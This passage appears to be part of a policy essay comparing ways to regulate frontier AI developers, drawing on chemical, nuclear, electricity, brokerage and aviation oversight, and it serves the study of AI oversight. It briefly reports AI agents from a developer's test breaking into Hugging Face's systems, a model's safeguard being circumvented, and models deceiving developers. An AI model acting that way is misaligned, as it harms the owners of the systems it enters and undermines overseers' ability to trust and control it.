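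Khan (2026), whose critique has the same title as the blueprint, points out that this gives an understaffed CAISI very little power. If CAISI could test only three of six new models in time, the other three could go on sale untested. A deadline protects developers from endless delay, but a better rule might let CAISI extend the deadline once by publishing its reasons.

Opponents of new regulation have several objections. The executive order warns that burdensome rules would stifle the innovation that keeps the United States ahead. Sriram Krishnan, then Trump's senior AI adviser, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The high revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's proposal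 only partly address this concern, because a growing company would face all the costs as soon as it crossed the thresholds.

Political abuse is a more serious objection because the government has already blocked two models without a licensing law. The South African news site TechCentral reports that in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said followed no rules or protocol. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warned that officials could now use export controls against any AI company that became "inconvenient".

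The episode weakens the case against a licensing law, because the government can act without one. A statute could require published grounds and a quick hearing before a judge. It would fully protect developers only if it also limited the use of export controls for the same purpose, since an administration could otherwise bypass the new procedure.

### Security gaps in the proposals

These arguments mostly concern what a model can do after release, and the proposals are much vaguer about theft. Anthropic would require a security programme that can withstand attacks by outsiders and insiders, "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Developers would run their own attack tests and report the types of weakness they found. But Anthropic's list of civil penalties covers missing evaluations, frameworks and incident reports, not inadequate security, so a company could be punished for lying about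 its protection but perhaps not for honestly describing weak protection. OpenAI would require developers to protect unreleased weights and undergo periodic outside assessments. Neither proposal specifies how capable an attacker the security must withstand.

Several of the proposals might not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's blueprint refers to incidents "involving deployed models", but OpenAI was testing an unreleased one. Under Anthropic's definition, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Legislators could avoid this gap if they defined a reportable incident by what happens to the victim. The owner of a computer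 needs to know if a developer's agent entered it without permission, whether the agent came from a product or a test.

### How the chemical programme fell behind

The US programme for high-risk chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), resembled RAND's model in several ways. The Department of Homeland Security assigned each site to a risk tier, approved its security plan and inspected it. In 2013 government auditors estimated that the department might need seven to nine more years to review a backlog of about 3,100 plans. The department later sped up and cleared most of the backlog.

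An AI regulator is unlikely to face a backlog on this scale because, as Khan notes, there are only about five leading developers. Khan adds that government staff might assess them faster than a new market of private auditors would. But each plan would be far more complicated than a typical chemical site's, and the regulator would have to review it again whenever the developer moved its model weights or changed its network.

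CFATS also depended on companies to identify themselves. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The owner had never reported its ammonium nitrate to the programme. Investigators did not find that better security would have prevented the explosion, but the department could not have inspected a site it did not know about. Frontier training is harder to hide, and an AI regulator could check the register against records from cloud providers and chip suppliers.

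Keeping the requirements current proved harder. A site that followed the programme's decade-old cybersecurity guidance could still be exposed to newer attacks. A statute could require the regulator to review its guidance every six months and publish the result. That would not guarantee good revisions, but legislators would notice if none appeared.

The programme also lost its legal authority on 28 July 2023 because Congress did not renew it in time. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 that month to renew it, but one senator's objection prevented a quick vote in the Senate. The department could no longer inspect sites or require them to follow their plans, though it still offered voluntary help. Congress could avoid this by creating an AI regulator without an expiry date. Opponents would then need Congress to vote to abolish the regulator, and could not end it merely by delaying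 a renewal.

Permanent authority would not protect the regulator's budget or stop a president from appointing leaders who disliked its mission. RAND's five-member board would offer some protection if its members had staggered terms and the president could not dismiss them at will. US courts have become much more sympathetic to presidents who remove such officials, so this protection may not last.

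### What nuclear licensing adds

Nuclear power shows that a government can enforce demanding security rules for decades. An operator must show that it meets the rules to get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and it can't run a reactor or earn anything from the plant without one. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at operating plants. It also specifies the kind of attackers that guards must be able to defeat, and tests whether they can by staging a mock assault at each site at least every three years.

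The NRC also used its strongest sanction in 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room staff had slept on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years, and the NRC later fined its owner $1.25 million. The lost electricity sales hurt the owner far more than the fine. The case concerned safety rather than security, but it shows that a regulator can enforce a costly suspension even when customers want the product.

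Still, nuclear rules do not require operators to defend their plants against foreign governments that are enemies of the United States, because national defence is the government's job. These are the attackers that matter most for model weights, and a Tier 1 developer under RAND's model would have to withstand spies from foreign states. If Congress required this of a private company, the government would probably have to help by sharing classified warnings and vetting employees.

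Licensing is also slow. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two new reactors in 2008 and received their licence in 2012. An AI model would be out of date long before such a review ended. The government could instead license the site and the security system that protects the weights, since both can last for several generations of models. A developer that trained a new model on an approved site would need only a short check that the new weights had the same protection. The model's capabilities would need a separate evaluation.

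A dedicated regulator could be small. The 60 investigators estimated earlier for ten developers would cost $24 million a year, or $2.4 million per developer, if each investigator cost $400,000 including overheads. The NRC recovers most of its budget through industry fees, and an AI regulator could do the same. Congress should still set the budget, so that a developer could not punish the regulator by withholding its fee. Even with that budget, the regulator might struggle to hire people who could earn several times as much at a frontier company. OpenAI suggests the flexible hiring rules that the government used for its semiconductor programme, and temporary postings for experienced engineers.

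### Slow rules and conflicting ones

Writing rules can take years even when Congress has agreed on the goal. Khan cites a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain their final decision. This process makes it harder for one company to rewrite a rule quietly, but an AI regulator that used it to revise output limits might always be a generation behind current models.

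As suggested earlier, Congress could define urgent duties, such as the 72-hour report, in the statute and leave technical limits to the regulator. Setting those limits through a faster procedure, with a full review afterwards, would save time, although a rushed limit might occasionally be unworkable.

Overriding state laws early is risky because few rules are settled. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan warns that if Congress does this before CAISI has its standards and tests, California's law will be gone with nothing to replace it. Anthropic would accept a federal law overriding state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and only on the specific matters the federal law covered.

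Industry groups have a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure rests on the group's own assumptions and covers every kind of AI law, so it is weak evidence of what a few security rules for a few developers would cost. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules at a debate in December because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

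### Developers in other countries

A US statute cannot give inspectors access to a data centre in Beijing. Like the EU, the United States could make security a condition of selling in its market, but that would not affect developers that don't sell there. TechCentral notes that some Chinese developers publish their weights, which no authority can recall. Opponents of regulation can therefore argue that strict rules would slow American companies but not their rivals.

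This argument is stronger against delaying releases than against protecting weights. A developer with poor security can lose its lead if a rival steals its best model. If a secure site costs $300 million and the model cost $3 billion to develop, the developer spends an extra 10 per cent to avoid giving the model to a competitor. Regulation could still hurt American companies if it imposed expensive controls that didn't stop theft, or made them wait months for an inspector.

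A US regulator would have less control over AI agents developed abroad. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American hospital, the regulator could not suspend the developer's model training, and a criminal charge might have little effect. US rules would still reduce the number of dangerous agents, because they would cover several of the leading developers. Against the rest, hospitals would have to rely on their own defences and any incident reporting the two governments agreed on.

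## Industry enforcement under government supervision

A government regulator would have to compete with frontier developers for the same engineers. Co-regulation could reduce that competition by leaving most of the work to the industry, while a public authority keeps the power to overrule it.

The industry body in Mitch and colleagues' study has no government authority over it, so they did not rate government-supervised industry enforcement for AI. The best evidence comes from electricity, stockbroking and aircraft manufacturing, where supervised self-regulation has a long and mixed record.

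### Rules that companies write and a regulator approves

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed the theory of enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A company writes rules to suit its own operations and submits them to a regulator, which sends them back if they are too weak. The company's compliance staff then look for violations. If managers ignore a serious finding, the head of compliance must tell the regulator, which can punish the company for breaking its own rules. Government inspectors mainly check that the compliance staff are doing their job.

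Suppose a regulator has approved a developer's security rules, which require two people to sign off on every copy of its model weights. The developer's security department finds 40 copies with only one sign-off, but the head of research refuses to slow his team down. The security chief would have to inform the regulator. The regulator could act quickly, because the company could hardly argue that its own rule was unclear or unworkable. California's law requires developers to write rules and penalizes them for breaking those rules, but it doesn't require the government to approve them, so a developer there can set itself an easy rule.

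Ayres and Braithwaite want the regulator to respond to violations in steps, which they draw as a pyramid. It starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings, fines and criminal charges to suspending or revoking a licence. Most cases should end near the bottom, but only because companies know the regulator can reach the top. A regulator whose only penalty is closing a company has little influence over minor faults, because companies know it will rarely do so. The regulator should start higher up the pyramid when a company has hidden the fault.

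A regulator that works this closely with companies may begin to serve their interests. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to bring a case if the regulator does not. In AI security, some of that information would help a thief, so the groups' experts would need vetting and secure access.

Industry enforcement under government supervision is the strongest reading of the claim that a credible body should make developers responsible for enforcement. Developers do the daily work, but a government supervisor can reject their rules and punish them. The weak point is that a developer's security chief depends on the company for pay and promotion, and may keep quiet about problems. Boeing used its own employees in a similar way, while power companies and brokers each rely on an industry-wide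 organisation.

### Electricity before and after the 2005 law

On 9 November 1965 a power failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, leaving about 30 million people without electricity. Power companies responded in 1968 by founding the organisation now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote operating standards, but compliance was voluntary and uneven.

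On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. The company's alarm software had failed, so its control room staff did not realise how serious the problem was. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. A US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and the regional grid coordinator had violated several of NERC's standards. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

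Congress did this in 2005 and divided the work between NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC):

1. NERC starts work on a standard, either on its own initiative or because FERC orders it to address a particular problem.
2. Industry experts write a draft, which normally needs a two-thirds majority in a weighted vote of power companies and other interested groups.
3. NERC's board adopts the standard and submits it to FERC.
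4. FERC approves the standard or sends it back.
5. NERC and its regional organisations audit companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review. FERC can also investigate a company itself.

In 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty on a utility for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. NERC did not name the utility, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy. The penalty was small for a company of that size, but NERC could not have collected any penalty before 2005.

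The speed of the process has depended heavily on FERC. In April 2013 someone shot at a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The following March FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security, and NERC met the deadline. Standards for cold weather took much longer. After power plants froze in Texas and neighbouring states in 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter protection. In February 2021 plants froze again, millions of Texans lost power, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved the first mandatory standards for cold weather that August, ten years after the first report.

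Binding standards can also have the wrong scope. The 2019 US Government Accountability Office review that found gaps in NERC's cybersecurity standards also criticised the threshold for the stricter rules. These generally applied only to power plants with a capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts, a figure based on the loss of a single site. Attackers who disabled ten 1,000-megawatt plants, all below the threshold, could remove 10,000 megawatts from the grid. An AI standard based on the size of one training run could have a similar flaw if thieves could combine research secrets from several smaller projects.

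FERC is also handicapped because it can order NERC to propose a standard but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Suppose an industry body for AI, overseen by a supervisor with the same powers as FERC, proposed letting 100 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights. The supervisor could send the rule back, and do so again if the body returned with 50 gigabytes, but no limit would apply in the meantime. If the supervisor could write the rule itself, it could impose the 2-gigabyte limit from the earlier example.

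### Brokers who have to join

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has this stronger power over the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Firms generally have to join FINRA and remain members to trade securities for the public. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

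FINRA can impose substantial fines. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly because of system failures and misleading information. The fine was about 6 per cent of the parent company's 2020 revenue, three times the share that RAND suggested as a cap on fines for AI developers.

Compulsory membership did not prevent capture. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. After an investigation, the SEC in 1996 censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police these dealers. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and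 to give the public more seats on its board.

The supervisor was able to correct the industry body in this case, but it had help from two academics who could study the dealers' prices. Nobody outside a frontier developer can see how many copies of its weights exist, so an AI supervisor would need its own access to developers' logs. Without that access, it might never learn that the industry body had overlooked a problem.

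Sometimes both the industry body and its government supervisor fail. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud despite repeated warnings. FINRA's examiners, who had limited authority over the part of his business that ran the fraud, missed it too. FINRA also failed to act on warnings about Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit, partly because staff doubted that the certificates fell within their jurisdiction. An AI industry body with authority only over released models might likewise ignore signs of trouble in a training network.

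The law limits what a private body can do by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI industry body that tried to shut down a developer on its own would be open to the same legal challenge. If a threat is urgent, the government supervisor should be able to order the shutdown itself within hours.

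### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The Boeing unit that did this had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight control software, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. A faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off repeatedly. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

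Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and inquiries found that key FAA staff did not understand the change. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and judged the result catastrophic. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with this authority, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

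The FAA was also at fault. The House committee described cases in which the agency's managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. A chief inspector who reports a danger needs someone at the agency who will act on it.

These failures do not prove that the FAA should inspect everything itself. An expert committee that advised the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound overall, and US air travel had become extremely safe while the FAA relied on it. Congress kept the system but tightened it that December. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with their work. In 2019 the FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for every new 737 MAX, and it began to return part of this work to Boeing only in September 2025.

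A developer could repeat the MCAS mistake with an AI agent. Suppose the supervisor approves a test of an agent that can only read files. Engineers later let the agent run commands on other machines, but treat this as a small update and continue under the original approval. An employee authorised to act for the supervisor should have to report any such increase in access before the test continues. Unless that employee can contact the supervisor directly and is protected from dismissal, they will probably fail to report increases when a launch date is close.

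### Hassabis's plan for an AI version of FINRA

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's agents ended an attack on Hugging Face that had not yet been disclosed. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the body on FINRA, with industry providing most of the money and the federal government overseeing it. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

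In his essay, Hassabis promises independent technical experts on the board but doesn't specify how many. Axios interviewed him and reports in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wants them to form a majority. He hoped the body would start work before the end of the year.

The first phase would have added little to existing policy, because President Trump's June executive order already provided for voluntary access up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, who had lobbied against those drafts, welcomed the shorter period because developers could comply without delaying their models. Hassabis's plan did add a specialised body that could later make testing compulsory.

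The plan does less for security. It would require tests of what models can do, but only encourage developers to maintain strong internal cybersecurity and vet important staff. A company could therefore pass every test and still store its weights carelessly. A test before release also would not have covered the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack. Thomas would close this second gap by requiring models to pass safety tests before developers use them internally.

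Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all praised the proposal within about a day. Dario Amodei agreed that Washington should regulate frontier models but preferred a government agency with the power to block them. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that without compulsion "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard", as quoted by TechCentral. He argued that international bodies on money laundering and bank safety had worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them.

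The Trump administration was considering a similar body. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Supporters hoped it would satisfy both banks worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and developers tired of improvised restrictions. Sacks complained that the United States was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

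The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation had circulated inside the administration and then stalled. The order reportedly lacked support there, and the companies then turned to SAFA. SAFA lacks the government oversight that, in the FINRA model, corrected the Nasdaq dealers' association.

Even a signed order would not have created a true equivalent of FINRA. Thomas explains that only Congress can make membership compulsory, give the rules legal force and create a lasting antitrust exemption. He suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Federal agencies could then buy only from companies that followed the resulting standards.

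### Who would supervise, govern and pay

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that the choice of institutional form "was never the hard part". The details matter more, starting with which agency supervises the industry body. Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, but Congress gave FERC a similar role over NERC. The SEC has experience supervising such bodies, but Thomas notes that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around CAISI's testing staff and separate it from NIST, which does not regulate companies.

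Thomas argues that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so no supervisor will be safe from political control. He therefore relies on the industry body's own board for independence. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Even if all 10 industry governors vote together, they need two public governors for a majority.

Those numbers protect the public only if the public governors are independent in practice. Under Thomas's plan, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This would keep out people the industry could not respect, but it would also let developers reject a candidate for being too strict. A better rule might let the industry reject one or two candidates for each seat and then let the independent governors choose alone.

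The supervisor should also decide which companies the rules cover. Thomas gives it this job because established developers have an interest in setting the scope to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if it met the same requirements.

The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its fee. Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, so a staff of 60 would cost $60 million. A levy of 0.06 per cent on $100 billion of computing sales would cover their pay. Computers for testing would add to the cost. A company that owns its data centres might pay nothing unless the law also covered computing for internal use.

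Developers would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the industry body before they could sign off on an evaluation. An officer could lose the licence for approving a false report. Officers who resigned in protest could still use theirs at another employer. The Boeing inquiries suggest that a licence would help but not be enough. Few companies build frontier models, so an officer known for stopping launches may have trouble finding a job at another one.

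### Private verifiers with government recognition

A government could recognise several private organisations instead of one industry body, and let developers choose between them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that such organisations certify developers who volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The organisations could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball prefers this to a single government regulator partly because nobody yet knows which approach works best.

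As with an industry body, the value of taking part limits how strict the standard can be, because a developer has little reason to spend more on complying than it expects to save in misuse claims. A certified company also has less incentive to prevent misuse, because it no longer has to fear those claims. The protection from misuse claims has nothing to do with theft, and a verifier would have to add weight security to its own requirements because Ball's list of possible safeguards concentrates on model behavior and developer disclosure.

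California came close to adopting the bargain. Under an earlier version of the state's bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal.

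On 9 September 2026 the governor signed a much weaker version, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Developers do not have to use a verifier. Verifiers may charge developers market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. An audit under a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit but does not settle the case.

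The governor also signed a companion law, AB 1405. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell these audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not review its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the company in the subject being audited. The audit report must describe what the auditor could not examine. Employees can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

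| Question | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Auditors that apply for state recognition | Anyone who sells an audit of compliance with state AI law |
| When does it apply? | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No, unless another law requires an audit |
| What can the state do to a bad auditor? | Suspend or end its recognition | Remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general |

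Both laws regulate the auditor more than the developer. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company that paid for it, and neither law requires the company to publish the report or send it to the state, so a developer can keep a bad result private. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The signed version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

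### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Developers that choose their own verifier have a reason to prefer a lenient one, as do merchants that choose their own scanning services. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The SEC recognised the leading agencies, but the banks that created mortgage securities chose which agencies to pay for ratings, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

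Shopping can defeat the system even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a developer's security is inadequate and each verifier has a 90 per cent chance of noticing. If the developer can hire several, hide the failures and show the public one pass, its chance of getting a certificate is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of verifiers it tries, assuming that their mistakes are independent.

| Verifiers tried | Chance of at least one pass |
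|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

Five attempts at a $1 million audit would cost $5 million, far less than the $300 million secure building in the earlier example. A simple remedy is to make the verifier register each audit with the supervisor before starting it and file the result afterwards. The supervisor would then see the four failed audits as well as the one that earned the certificate.

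Audits work better still when the company doesn't choose its auditor, according to an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared the usual system with a reformed one across 473 plants. In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

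Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The reforms made false reports of compliance much rarer, and the plants in the reformed group reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of assigning auditors at random. Measuring smoke is also easier than testing a network's security. But the experiment provides stronger evidence than most studies of regulation, because the plants that received the reforms were chosen at random.

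An AI supervisor could adopt most of this design. Developers would pay into a fund, and the supervisor would randomly assign each one a qualified verifier. With only a few verifiers and developers, this would often produce conflicts of interest, so the supervisor would first have to exclude any verifier that also sold consulting to the developer. Ball's competition between standards would be harder to preserve, though verifiers could still compete to get onto the list of qualified verifiers.

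### When supervised delegation held

In the older cases, delegation worked best when companies could not leave and the supervisor used its power to intervene.

| Case | Could a company avoid the rules? | What could the public authority do? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC before 2005 | Yes, by ignoring them | Very little | Violations contributed to the 2003 blackout |
| NERC since 2005 | No | Order, approve or reject a standard, but not rewrite it | Ten years without a binding rule on cold weather |
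| FINRA and its predecessor | Only by leaving the business | Rewrite rules and sanction the industry body | Capture in the 1990s and missed frauds |
| Boeing | No | Reject the design or take back the work | The FAA did not understand a critical change |
| California's AI verifiers | Yes, by not hiring one | Suspend or remove a verifier | Not yet in operation |

Legal power alone was not enough in any of these cases. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, and FERC could have ordered a cold weather standard years earlier. The SEC acted against the Nasdaq dealers' association after outsiders published evidence. So the supervisor also needs deadlines that force it to act and information sources the industry does not control.

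Frontier AI is also closer to aircraft manufacturing than to stockbroking. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms with little effect on anyone but that firm's customers, whereas the FAA oversees one of only two large makers of passenger jets. With about five leading developers, an AI industry body would depend on each of them for money, engineers and information, and the government might depend on their models. A supervisor that depends on the industry will be tempted to accept its word.

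The supervisor would reduce the temptation at a modest cost by repeating some of the industry body's inspections. Suppose the body inspects developers' sites 200 times a year and its inspectors miss a serious fault in one visit out of five. If the supervisor's own team repeated 20 randomly chosen visits and found every fault, it would have about a 99 per cent chance of exposing at least one miss. If the inspectors missed a fault in only one visit out of 20, the chance would fall to about 64 per cent, and the supervisor would need to repeat about 45 visits to raise it to 90 per cent.
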